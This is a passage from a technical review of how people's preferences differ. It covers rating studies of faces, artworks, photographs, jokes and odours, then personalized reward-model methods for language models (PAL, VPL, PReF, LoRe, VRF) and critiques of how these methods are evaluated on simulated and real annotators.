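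The test is weaker for D3. Its offsets also come from the person's four numbers, so it can capture only quirks that people with similar numbers share. Nobody could predict the reaction to the grandmother's painting from a person's other ratings, so it would look like noise. If D3 doesn't improve prediction, such reactions could still be common.

### Faces

The table gives the main results as gains in correlation between predicted and actual judgments. The face data include two experiments by Xu and colleagues and two sets of attractiveness ratings, the London Set and SCUT-FBP5500. LAPIS contains ratings of artworks, EVA and AADB of photographs, and Jester of jokes.

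| Dataset | Judgment | People tested | Judgments used per person | Gain of D1 over D0 | Further gain of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, experiment 1 | Similarity of faces | 1,751 | about 42 arrangements | +0.001 | +0.018 |
| Xu, experiment 2 | Similarity of faces | 1,682 | about 34 arrangements | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| London Set | Attractiveness of faces | 2,501 | 20 ratings | +0.033 | +0.001 |
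| SCUT-FBP5500 | Attractiveness of faces | 60 | 500 ratings | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| LAPIS | Artworks | 551 | 100 ratings | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| EVA | Photographs | 175 | 100 ratings | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| AADB | Photographs | 55 | 100 ratings | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Jester | Jokes | 5,517 | 50 ratings | +0.056 | +0.004 |

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, each participant repeatedly arranged faces from a set of 20, placing those with similar personalities close together. The population's average distances predicted a new person's arrangements with a correlation of 0.295. D1 raised this to 0.338, and D2 and D3 reached 0.341 and 0.337, so reweighting appeared to be enough. In the London Set, D1 used 20 ratings from a new person to predict their remaining ratings with a correlation of 0.622, compared with 0.590 for the population average. D2 again added almost nothing.

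Higashi tested whether the arrangement experiment could have detected more than reweighting by simulating participants who were as inconsistent as the real ones but also mixed the shared dimensions in personal ways. D2 beat D1 by 0.009 on the simulated participants and by 0.002 on the real ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.002 to 0.006). But the simulated judgments were easier to predict than the real ones, so the experiment was probably less sensitive than this comparison suggests.

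The first experiment, in which D2 had the advantage, is hard to interpret. Its participants were less consistent, and D1 gained nothing on simulated people who were equally inconsistent, even when they differed only in emphasis. D2 still beat D1 by 0.015 on those simulated people, because D1 had stopped using the personal numbers in some training runs. D2's advantage of 0.018 with real participants may therefore have little to do with how people differ.

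Similarity judgments also can't show whether people prefer opposite ends of a dimension. If one person finds trustworthy faces appealing and another finds them dull, both may still place two trustworthy faces side by side, because flipping a dimension leaves every distance unchanged. For similarity, D2 therefore tests only whether people combine the dimensions differently. Evidence of opposite preferences has to come from ratings.

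### The sign check

Even with ratings, a small gap between D2 and D1 doesn't rule out reversals. D1 learns its own dimensions, so it can include the same quality twice with opposite signs, as the non-negative model did in Eldagla and colleagues' simulation. Higashi found that this happened in LAPIS, where the preference between abstract and figurative art was opposite to the population's for 16 percent of raters under D1 and 17 percent under D2.

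Higashi therefore added a check that keeps the eight dimensions D2 learned but doesn't use the networks that infer people's numbers and weights. It estimates each rater's weights by regressing some of their ratings on those dimensions, then uses the weights to predict the rater's other ratings. It also predicts those ratings with restricted weights, which are the population weights multiplied by whatever non-negative numbers fit the rater best. If the restricted weights predict worse, strengthening or weakening the population's tastes can't fully account for that rater's ratings.

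For faces, the restriction did little or no harm. In the London Set it raised the correlation by 0.045, because it removed some of the noise in weights estimated from only 82 faces. That gain could hide a few raters whose weights really are reversed. SCUT-FBP5500 is a less noisy test because each of its 60 raters judged 5,500 faces. There the restriction lowered the correlation by only 0.002, and no rater's weights were opposed to the population's overall. But if 5 percent of people had opposed weights, a random sample of 60 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

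For the artworks in LAPIS, by contrast, the restriction reduced the correlation by 0.046 on average, and by more than 0.02 for 53 percent of raters. Higashi found that the direction in which raters' weights varied most accounted for 64 percent of their variance. This direction corresponded closely to whether a rater preferred abstract or figurative works, and 28 percent of raters were on the opposite side of it from the population.

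The figure depends on the method. It was 24 and 30 percent with two other sets of image features. Only 17 percent of LAPIS raters preferred abstract works outright, and only 9.6 percent had weights that pointed away from the population's across all eight dimensions combined. A rater can disagree with the majority about abstraction and still share enough of its other tastes to agree with it overall.

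These raters do not appear to be a separate type. Their scores on the axis had a single peak, and the population's position was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A bell curve centred there would have 27 percent of its area on the far side of zero, almost exactly the share Higashi found. In simulations where raters' weights varied continuously along the axis, D2 beat D1 by 0.032, close to the 0.021 in the real data. When a separate 10 percent of simulated raters had reversed tastes, the advantage was only 0.005. Two overlapping groups can also produce a single peak, so these results don't exclude clusters, but the data can be explained without them.

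### Photographs, jokes and odours

Results differ between the two photograph datasets. In EVA, allowing reversals added slightly more than reweighting had. In AADB, reweighting helped more, and the further gain from reversals was not statistically significant. EVA has more raters, but D2 kept most of its advantage when Higashi cut the EVA sample to 68 raters, the initial number in AADB. The datasets also differ in their photographs, rating scales and number of ratings per photograph (at least 30 in EVA, about five in AADB), and Higashi couldn't determine which of these differences matters.

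The joke ratings show that weak consensus doesn't imply many reversals. Jokes' average ratings predicted a new person's ratings with a correlation of only 0.34, the lowest of the ten datasets except Xu and colleagues' face arrangements, yet allowing reversals added just 0.004. The sign check was inconclusive because raters had a median of only 70 usable jokes each and their estimated weights were unstable.

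Jester is also the dataset where the low-dimensional models missed the most. Higashi compared them with a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings directly from other people's ratings without reducing everyone to a few numbers. With 50 ratings per person, collaborative filtering gained about 0.10 over the population average. D1 gained 0.056 with eight dimensions and about 0.07 with 16, and adding more barely helped. The remaining gap could be due to further dimensions of taste, or to the network not inferring people's numbers well enough from their ratings.

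When 55 people rated how pleasant 480 molecules smelled, personal weights gave no detectable gain. People did disagree, since 68 percent of the variance remained after removing each rater's and each molecule's average. These remaining differences correlated at 0.31 when people smelled the same molecule again, so roughly a fifth of all the variance was a stable personal reaction. Neither D1 nor collaborative filtering could predict much of it from other people's ratings. This would be expected if reactions to odours were highly idiosyncratic, but 55 raters may also be too few to reveal shared dimensions.

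### The same artworks with different raters

A second group has rated some of the LAPIS artworks, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the art from those of the raters. For *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 2,345 of the works, along with fashion photographs and landscape videos. They recruited most participants through their institution's mailing list in Japan and kept 129 participants after quality checks. Two thirds were Japanese, and almost all the rest were Chinese. The original LAPIS raters were mainly Europeans who answered an open call to the public.

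Individual differences were much smaller in the second group. With 100 ratings per person, D1 gained 0.028 over D0 and D2 added another 0.007, compared with 0.123 and 0.021 in LAPIS. Only 3.1 percent of raters had weights pointing away from the population's. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because D1 still gained 0.093 when Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 raters with 227 ratings each. Raters in the second group were also less consistent. The correlation between a person's repeated ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.71 in LAPIS. But that lowers the highest correlation any model could reach by only about 9 percent, so it can't explain most of the difference in D1's gains.

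The share of people with reversed tastes is therefore not a fixed property of art. The two samples differ in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, so Higashi's data can't show which of these made the difference.

The dimensions carried over between the two groups better than the amount of disagreement did. When Higashi applied a model trained on the second group to LAPIS raters, it gained 0.085, while a model trained on LAPIS gained 0.043 on the second group. So components learned from a fairly uniform group could still describe a more varied one. Both models started from the same image features, which probably helped.

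Unusual taste in art also did not predict unusual taste in fashion or landscapes. Higashi's measures of reversal were uncorrelated across the three domains, although people whose weights were close to the population's in one domain tended to be close in the others. This evidence is weak because the models described the fashion and landscape images poorly. If the result holds, a person's weights for one subject may be a poor guide to their weights for another.

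The four numbers that describe each rater also predicted little about the rater's demographics. When inferred from 40 London Set ratings, they accounted for 71 percent of the variance in how strongly raters preferred male or female faces. But they correctly predicted which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a rater belonged to only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In LAPIS, they accounted for over 80 percent of the variance in preference for abstract works and essentially none of the variance in age. The results for preferences are unsurprising, because both the numbers and the preferences come from the same people's ratings. The demographic results show that demographic groups don't correspond to the main axes of taste in these samples, but demographics could still have a small effect that the four numbers don't capture, since they were chosen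 to predict ratings.

### From image ratings to comparisons of text

The gains from personal weights are small in absolute terms, except for artworks. Squaring the correlations gives a rough share of variance explained. Personal weights raise that share from about 35 to 39 percent for the attractiveness of faces in the London Set, and from about 19 to 31 percent for artworks in LAPIS. Allowing reversals raises the LAPIS figure to 33 percent.

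A small gain in prediction can still be most of the possible gain, because people are inconsistent. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, D1 predicted a participant's held-out arrangements better than the participant's own other arrangements did (a correlation of 0.338 against 0.314). In another dataset, people picked the odd one out of three faces. D1 matched 64.2 percent of their choices, while the majority vote of about 23 other people matched 62.5 percent.

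Higashi also reports how often D1 predicts which of two stimuli a person rated higher when the population rates them almost equally. This measure is similar to the comparisons used to train language models. Guessing would be right half the time. D1 was right for 57 percent of these pairs in the London Set, 62 percent in LAPIS, 56 percent in EVA, 66 percent in AADB and 54 percent in Jester. Personal weights should help most on such pairs, so the improvement across all pairs would be smaller.

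Dense ratings have clear advantages over most preference data for language models. The median LAPIS rater judged 479 artworks, enough to estimate the direction of a person's weights from their answers alone. Prediction required much less data, and 20 ratings in LAPIS gave about three quarters of the gain that 100 did. Twenty choices between two responses provide less information than 20 LAPIS ratings, which used a scale from 0 to 100.

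But Higashi fixed the number of dimensions in advance and asked how people use them, so the study doesn't measure how many dimensions preferences have. Changing the settings within a modest range didn't alter the conclusions, but a model that gives each person four numbers can't show that four are enough. The results for jokes suggest that they sometimes aren't. Higashi also didn't preregister the analysis, forming the four hypotheses after looking at the first dataset and explaining the artwork results only after seeing them.

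We also can't tell from the images how common reversals are among annotators. Few people would knowingly prefer a response that is false or ignores an instruction. Length, tone and political slant seem more likely to divide people, as abstraction does. How often reversals occur would depend on the prompts and, judging by the two groups who rated the same art, on who the annotators were.

Jester is the only text dataset in the study, and its personal weights didn't carry over to jokes outside the training set. The jokes' embeddings predicted even the average rating of a new joke poorly, with a correlation of 0.21. The model had only 150 jokes to learn from, and the embeddings came from a much smaller model than those behind modern reward models, which may well do better.

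## Reward models built from a few shared components

Higashi could estimate people's weights directly because most of them had judged dozens or hundreds of images. Annotators who compare chatbot responses usually make far fewer choices, sometimes only four each. Six methods proposed since 2024 try to predict a person's choices from this little data. All six describe each person with a list of numbers and learn everything else from the whole group's comparisons. But the numbers represent different things in different methods, and some methods don't require preferences to have low rank.

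### Ideal points and latent vectors

PAL, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the ideal point model that Coombs published in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This can describe someone who dislikes both terse and exhaustive answers, which a single weight on detail can't do.

PAL learns K prototypes for the whole population and describes each person as a mixture of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Bose and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the prototypes are ideal points. A neural network maps the person's mixture and each response's embedding into a new space, and the person prefers responses that land near their own point. In the second, the prototypes are preference mappings that each turn a prompt into a direction in the space of responses. The person's weights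 combine these directions into one, and a response scores higher the further it lies in that direction. Bose and colleagues note that the second version is a special case of the weighted sum of components, so its table of log-odds has rank at most K.

The first version has no such limit. If a person's ideal point is z and two responses lie at f₁ and f₂, the difference between the squared distances gives log-odds of

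2z·(f₁ − f₂) − (‖f₁‖² − ‖f₂‖²)

This has the same form as the earlier example of people who differ only in the answer length they prefer. In a d-dimensional space, the rank can reach d + 1, with one component for each dimension and one that has the same weight for everybody. If the network were linear, the K prototypes would lower the limit to K. A nonlinear network can map the mixtures onto a curved surface that spans many more dimensions. Bose and colleagues ran PAL with a 512-dimensional preference space, so a small number of prototypes doesn't imply a low rank.

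Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues (2024), is more flexible still. One network, the encoder, turns a person's comparisons into a latent vector, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network scores a response using this vector and the response's embedding. During training, the encoder produces a range of plausible vectors and the model samples from it, which trains the second network to give sensible scores for people outside the training data. For a new person, the model only needs to run their comparisons through the encoder, without further fitting. Because the second network can combine the vector and the embedding in any way, even a person described by two numbers could have preferences that no small set of components reproduces. VPL's accuracy is therefore not evidence that preferences have either low or high rank.

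### Weighted sums of components

Three groups proposed the weighted sum at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call the components reward features. They describe the three methods as the same architecture, which is nearly right, except that LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while the other two allow negative weights.

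All three work in two stages. They first learn the components together with the weights of the annotators in the training data. They then freeze the components and fit only each new person's weights. The second stage is ordinary logistic regression, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The first stage is harder because the components and weights are multiplied together, so training can end in a poor solution depending on the random starting values.

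PReF avoids this by starting from a rough estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition of the table gives approximate weights for the annotators and component values for the pairs. They train a language model to predict those component values from the text, then adjust the model and the weights together to make the observed choices as likely as possible. When they started from random values instead, results varied much more from one training run to the next, especially for new users.

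PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer, it selects the pair of responses whose predicted log-odds are most uncertain. Suppose the components are detail and warmth, and the user has answered five questions about pairs that differ only in detail. Their weight on detail is now roughly known, but their weight on warmth is still unknown, so the next pair should differ in warmth. Answers that the model could already predict add little information. A choice with a predicted probability of 50 percent carries about two and a half times as much information about the weights as one with a predicted probability of 88 percent. PReF can also generate the pair itself, with one response far along the uncertain direction and the other equally far in the opposite direction. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones,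 and they estimate that a new user needs to answer 10 to 20.

LoRe is the simplest of the three. It takes a 4,096-number embedding from an existing reward model, leaves that model unchanged, and makes each component a linear function of the embedding. With five components and 643 training users, it has about 24,000 parameters to fit, compared with more than two million for PAL and VPL in the set-up Bose and colleagues used.

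Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training comparisons and its error across the population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each annotator makes. If the number of annotators m grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is lowest when each comparison comes from a new annotator, which favours asking many people a few questions each. But a model with a small gap can still have a large error, and one comparison per annotator would leave nothing from which to learn that annotator's weights.

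They also warn that a model with too many components may turn into a separate reward model for each annotator. Such a model can fit any set of preferences. Saying that preferences are a weighted sum of general features is therefore an empirical claim only if there are far fewer features than people.

### Uncertainty about a person's weights

Estimates of a person's weights from only a few choices are very uncertain. LoRe and the reward-feature model still use a single best estimate, and so does PReF once it has finished asking questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called VRF that keeps track of the uncertainty.

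VRF turns each of a person's comparisons into a bell curve in 64-dimensional space. The centre of the curve is a guess at the person's position, and a narrower curve means a more reliable guess. VRF then multiplies the curves together, which gives reliable guesses more influence. For example, in one dimension, a guess of 0 with variance 1 and a guess of 1 with variance 0.25 combine into a position of 0.8 with variance 0.2. Each component also has a bell curve in this space. The closer the person's combined curve is to a component's curve, in both centre and width, the more weight that component gets for that person. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe.

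VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the components conflict. Suppose a person puts a weight of one half on each of two components, which favour the first response by 3 and −1. The weighted sum is 1, so the usual formula gives a 73 percent chance of choosing the first response. VRF divides the sum by a factor that grows with the spread of the two values, which lowers the chance to 65 percent. This adjustment never changes which response VRF predicts. It also can't distinguish a person who really cares equally about two conflicting things from one about whom the model has too little information.

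### The design of PRISM

PRISM is the main source of real people's choices in this work. Its roughly 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At each step they scored responses from several models, and researchers later convert these scores into comparisons. Participants also described their values and rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

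The average participant had five or six conversations. The number of comparisons these yield depends on how the scores are converted. Bose and colleagues kept participants with at least six conversations and used about four comparisons to learn each person's weights and a similar number for testing. Lee and colleagues compared the highest- and lowest-scored responses from every interaction, which gave about 18 comparisons per person.

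Almost no two participants judged the same pair of responses. PReF's singular value decomposition can't find shared dimensions without that overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated annotators instead.

### Simulated annotators and the dimensions built into them

Simulated annotators can all judge the same pairs, as many as the researcher likes. But whoever designs them also decides, or at least limits, how many dimensions their preferences have. The table shows who made the choices in each experiment.

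| Experiment | Method tested | Who made the choices | Dimensions by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | PReF | 84 users, all played by GPT-4o | 7 |
| PRISM profiles | PReF | GPT-4o, playing about 1,500 real participants | Not fixed |
| PersonalLLM | LoRe, VRF | 2,000 mixtures of ten reward models | At most 10 |
| Text features | Reward features | Formulas that like or dislike each feature | 13 |
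| Reward models as users | Reward features | 8 or 10 reward models | At most 8 or 10 |
| Volunteers | PReF | 28 people | Unknown |
| TL;DR summaries | LoRe, VRF | 40 people | Unknown |
| PRISM | LoRe, VRF | About 1,250 people | Unknown |

For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes (length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence), each with two opposite traits. Each user has one trait from each of two attributes, such as concise and formal. There are 21 ways to choose the attributes and four ways to choose the traits, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o received the two traits as an instruction and judged the same 100 pairs for every user. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the users could disagree along at most seven dimensions.

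Shenfeld and colleagues fitted eight components. When they asked GPT-4 to name the main axes from the responses at either end of each, the names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". So PReF can recover at least some of the dimensions built into the data. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many dimensions people's preferences have.

The Attributes users also make personal weights look unusually valuable. For every user who wants long answers, another wants short ones, so the assigned preferences cancel out in the average. A single reward model can therefore learn only the preferences GPT-4o shows regardless of its instructions. Personal weights would have a much smaller advantage in a population with strong shared preferences.

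On this dataset PReF scored 83 percent after ten answers, VPL 80 percent and PAL 59 percent. After only five answers, VPL was ahead of PReF by 78 percent to 77. Shenfeld and colleagues call the measure AUC-ROC in their text but label the same figures as win rates in the table. On AUC-ROC, guessing scores 50 percent and perfect prediction 100.

Their second dataset combines real profiles with simulated choices. GPT-4o received a PRISM participant's profile, including age, religion, stated values and ratings of desired qualities, and picked the response that this person would probably prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues collected choices for 50 profiles on each of 2,262 response pairs, or about 110,000 in total. According to the appendix, GPT-4o made all the choices, although the main text describes the dataset as adding simulated annotations to PRISM. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote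 one response in each pair by revising the original response to suit a randomly chosen participant.

The elbow near six components comes from this table, so it reflects how GPT-4o turns profiles into choices between responses. Another model had tailored half of those responses to the same kind of profile. Shenfeld and colleagues defend the approach by citing PERSONA, an earlier project in which such simulated choices correlated highly with human ones. But a simulation can often match people's choices and still vary along fewer dimensions than people do. GPT-4o can use only the differences between people that the profiles mention, and it may reduce even those to a few stereotypes.

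The table was also only about 3 percent full. If the missing entries are treated as zeros, a standard result on random matrices implies that a component must explain roughly 2 percent of the variance in the answers to stand out from the noise. Weaker components would not show up in the plot of singular values, so even for these simulated users, six is closer to a minimum than an exact count of the components.

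Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset with even more of its structure built in. It contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten reward models have scored every response. To create a user, they draw ten random non-negative weights that sum to one. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores, and the user always prefers the response with the highest score to the one with the lowest. The table of users' scores therefore has rank at most 10, and each user has exactly the form that LoRe assumes. Unlike real annotators, these users are also perfectly consistent.

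A setting called α controls how the random weights are spread. Bose and colleagues use values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and call the resulting populations very diverse, moderately diverse and near uniform. The name "near uniform" is misleading, because the expected sum of squared weights, (1 + α)/(1 + 10α), is 0.55 at α = 0.1. This corresponds to a user who relies on about 1.8 reward models, whereas equal weights would give ten. In the other two populations, nearly every user relies on a single reward model. Those populations are close to ten clusters of identical people, so success on them doesn't show that a method can handle people who vary smoothly.

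Barreto and colleagues used thirteen features that a program can compute from the text, such as response length and number of adverbs. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes every feature with equal strength and always chooses accordingly. Raters like each feature with probability p. At p = 0.5 likes and dislikes balance, so the population has no shared preference, and at p = 1 all raters agree. Reward features predicted about 70 percent of a new rater's choices from ten examples. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than using that model unchanged, which suggests that training on everyone's pooled choices had discarded the information that distinguishes raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten examples in their prompts, performed at about chance.

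In these simulations, the number of components that worked best often differed from the number built in. Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high in the most varied populations only when the model learned 32 or more components, although 13 would have been enough if it had found the right ones. A network that learns the built-in features imperfectly can use extra components to compensate. On PersonalLLM, where the simulated users were built from ten reward models, VRF did best with eight components. Eldagla and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising at four components for annotators built from ten concepts. The number that predicts best for real annotators is therefore at best a rough guide to how many components underlie their preferences.

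In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used reward models as annotators, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on the choices of all but one and predicted the choices of the one left out. Because the reward models agreed so often, they kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. Reward features then matched or beat the non-personal model in most cases. But each reward model was trained on the pooled choices of many people, so the differences between individuals had already been averaged out. And with at most nine annotators in training, nine components could fit any preferences.

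### PReF's test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a revision of it. A model rewrote the default answer with many random combinations of traits, and the researchers used the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the revised answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57.4 to 76.6 percent).

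The test shows that components learned from GPT-4o's role-play of the Attributes users can capture something real people care about. It can't show how many components people's preferences have, because volunteers who cared about twenty other qualities could still have liked a shorter or more confident answer.

The test also doesn't show that the weights had to be personal. If nearly all the volunteers preferred concise, confident answers, PReF would have learned similar weights for each of them, and a single revised style would have beaten GPT-4o just as often. Ruling this out would require having the volunteers also judge revisions picked with someone else's weights or the group's average weights.

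The volunteers varied a good deal. If all of them had been equally likely to prefer the revision, 420 choices would have given an interval of about 4.5 points either side, less than half the reported width. In a breakdown covering 25 participants, some almost always chose the personalised answer and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not include what the second group cares about. That is plausible, and it would mean that people's preferences extend beyond the planted dimensions.

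### LoRe and VRF on real choices

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two sets of real choices, PRISM and TL;DR. In TL;DR, paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. On each set, they trained LoRe on half the people and fitted only the weights for the other half. They reported that LoRe predicted 66.5 percent of choices on TL;DR and 71.0 percent on PRISM, averaged over the two halves.

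On PRISM, LoRe was surprisingly accurate for new participants. With about four comparisons from each, it reached 71.0 percent, the same as for participants in its training data and ten points higher than a single reward model. PAL reached 70.8 percent for participants in its training data but only 59.0 percent for new ones, which is closer to what one would expect from so little data.

Lee and colleagues reran the methods on the same three datasets. The table gives the accuracies from both papers, averaged over training users and new users. The PersonalLLM rows use the population with the most concentrated weights, and the TL;DR rows use 150 comparisons per training worker.

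| Dataset | Results from | One model for all | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | LoRe paper | 86.4% | 93.8% | – |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | VRF paper | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR (people) | LoRe paper | 63.7% | 66.5% | – |
| TL;DR (people) | VRF paper | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM (people) | LoRe paper | 62.5% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM (people) | VRF paper | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

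The two papers used different language models and prepared the comparisons differently, so their absolute accuracies aren't comparable. The gap between LoRe and a single reward model is more informative, and it mostly disappears in the rerun. On PersonalLLM, where personal weights should help most, the single model beat PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe in all three populations. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues trained the whole language model, while Bose and colleagues fitted only a linear function of a frozen embedding. LoRe's original advantage may have come partly from being compared with a weak version of the single model.

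PReF had a different problem on PersonalLLM, where its components fitted users in its training data much better than new users. In the population with the most concentrated weights, it reached 94.4 percent for users in the training data, well above the single model, but only 81.1 percent for new users.

VRF improved on the single model by 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR. It uses both personal weights and a different training objective, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from each. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's objective with the usual one but kept the personal weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 percent, below the single model. VRF's lead over its closest competitor on PRISM was largest when it had only one comparison from each new participant. One comparison provides very little information about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better predictions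 for people in general.

Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 components and got the best results with 12 on PRISM and 8 on the other two datasets. They conclude that a small number of components is enough to capture the diversity of a population's preferences, but their results support only the narrower claim that adding more components to VRF didn't improve its predictions with this amount of data. Bose and colleagues also chose the number of components by accuracy on held-out data, from values between 2 and 50, but their accuracy tables don't list the values they chose.

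### A useful model does not need a true rank

These papers tend to conflate the claim that human preferences have low rank with the claim that a model with few components predicts well when each person has made few choices. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because with little data a model predicts better if it ignores real differences that are too small to estimate.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people differ in many unrelated tastes, and the variance of their weights is 2 for the first taste and halves with each one after that. The two options in every comparison differ by one unit on each taste. Estimating a weight from n choices then leaves an error with a variance of about 6/n. Unless the method shrinks uncertain weights towards the average, adding a component improves predictions only if the variance of people's weights on it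 is larger than this error variance. The best model therefore has two components with ten choices per person and nine with a thousand, although people's tastes are the same.

If VRF had shown no gains on PRISM, that result would also have been inconclusive. People's tastes might still vary along just five dimensions, but about nine comparisons per person might be too few to tell where anyone falls on them.

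TL;DR has enough data per person for a better test of whether further components keep helping as the number of choices grows. Its 40 workers made about 4,000 comparisons each on average, but Bose and colleagues used only 100 or 150 from each training worker because they wanted to show that LoRe works with little data. Even with all the comparisons, the sample of people would be small. Half the workers were set aside as new users, and 20 components can fit the remaining 20 exactly, whatever their preferences, so the eight components that Lee and colleagues used are not a large reduction.

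## Dimensions found in pooled comparisons: stated reasons, principal components and text features

The methods in the previous section give each annotator separate weights, so they require a record of who made each choice. Other studies look for a small number of dimensions in comparisons pooled from many people, without using that information. Pooled choices can show which qualities make people in general more likely to choose a response, but not how much people differ. Even so, researchers have described some of these dimensions as ways in which individuals differ.

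### Reasons written by GPT-4o

Vodrahalli and colleagues make the boldest claim of this kind, writing in their abstract that 21 categories capture more than 89 percent of "preference variation across individuals". Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two language models the same question and vote for the better response. They kept only English conversations with a single question and a clear winner, which left 18,319 comparisons.

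The dataset records votes but not the reasons for them, so Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the reasons. They gave it the question, both responses and the vote, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for the user's preference. In one case, it inferred a preference for conciseness from a response that solved a programming problem in a single line. After basic tidying, there were 4,469 distinct phrases. GPT-4o then merged similar phrases, in batches of fewer than 250, until 230 categories remained. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1 percent of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48 percent of comparisons), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent), and most comparisons belonged to two categories.

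The 89 percent is the share of the 4,469 phrases that fall into the 21 categories. It can't measure variation between individuals, because the calculation doesn't use the voters' identities. It also differs from the share of comparisons that the categories cover. Conciseness contains only 28 phrases, or 0.6 percent of the total, but applies to 15 percent of comparisons, while engagement contains 237 phrases and applies to 11 percent. If GPT-4o had worded its remarks about conciseness in more varied ways, the 89 percent would have been higher with the same votes.

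A few categories can cover every reason people give for their preferences, even when those preferences have high rank. Suppose four people each compare four pairs of explanations of a scientific idea. The second response in each pair is a plain explanation. The first adds an analogy in one pair, a worked example in another, a table in the third and a formal definition in the fourth. Each person finds a different addition helpful and the other three distracting. The table below gives the log-odds that each person prefers the first response.

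| Person | Analogy | Worked example | Table | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Finn | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gita | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Hugo | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

These people could truthfully explain every choice by saying that the response they chose was clearer, so one category would cover all of their stated reasons. But the table has rank 4, and each of its four dimensions accounts for exactly a quarter of the squared log-odds, so three components would miss a quarter of the total. With 100 people and 100 kinds of addition, "clarity" would still cover every choice, but the disagreement left after subtracting the average person would spread evenly over 99 dimensions.

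The number of categories can also overstate the number of dimensions. Vodrahalli and colleagues told GPT-4o to phrase each reason as a wish for more of something, so a preference for short answers falls under conciseness and a preference for long ones probably falls under thoroughness, though both may be positions on a single scale of length.

### What the 50 raters tested

Vodrahalli and colleagues also recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The raters saw which response the original user had preferred and selected one or more of six options to explain why. One option was a phrase GPT-4o had written for that comparison. Four were phrases it had written for other comparisons, drawn from the same category and topic, the same topic, the same category, or the whole dataset. The last was "other reason(s)".

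Raters selected the phrase written for the comparison more than 70 percent of the time, much more often than the phrases drawn from the whole dataset. GPT-4o's reasons therefore seem plausible to people and are specific to the comparison. Raters selected "other reason(s)" 8.35 percent of the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90 percent of real human preferences.

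That conclusion doesn't follow. The raters were explaining strangers' choices, and they were shown five ready-made reasons, one of which GPT-4o had tailored to the case. People who would have given a different reason unprompted may well accept a plausible one from a list. GPT-4o also had the user's vote when it wrote the reason. If the user had voted the other way, it could probably have written an equally plausible one, for example by praising the longer response for its thoroughness instead of the shorter one for its brevity.

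The categories can still help describe a dataset or steer a model. When Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned models on the comparisons labelled with conciseness, responses became 60 percent shorter. But a quality can be easy to name and train for even if only half of people want it.

### Principal components of the differences between responses

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions in the text itself rather than in stated reasons. They call their method Decomposed Reward Models. They used 550,000 comparisons from several sources, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted a language model's embedding of the rejected response from its embedding of the chosen one. This gives a difference vector z with 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model.

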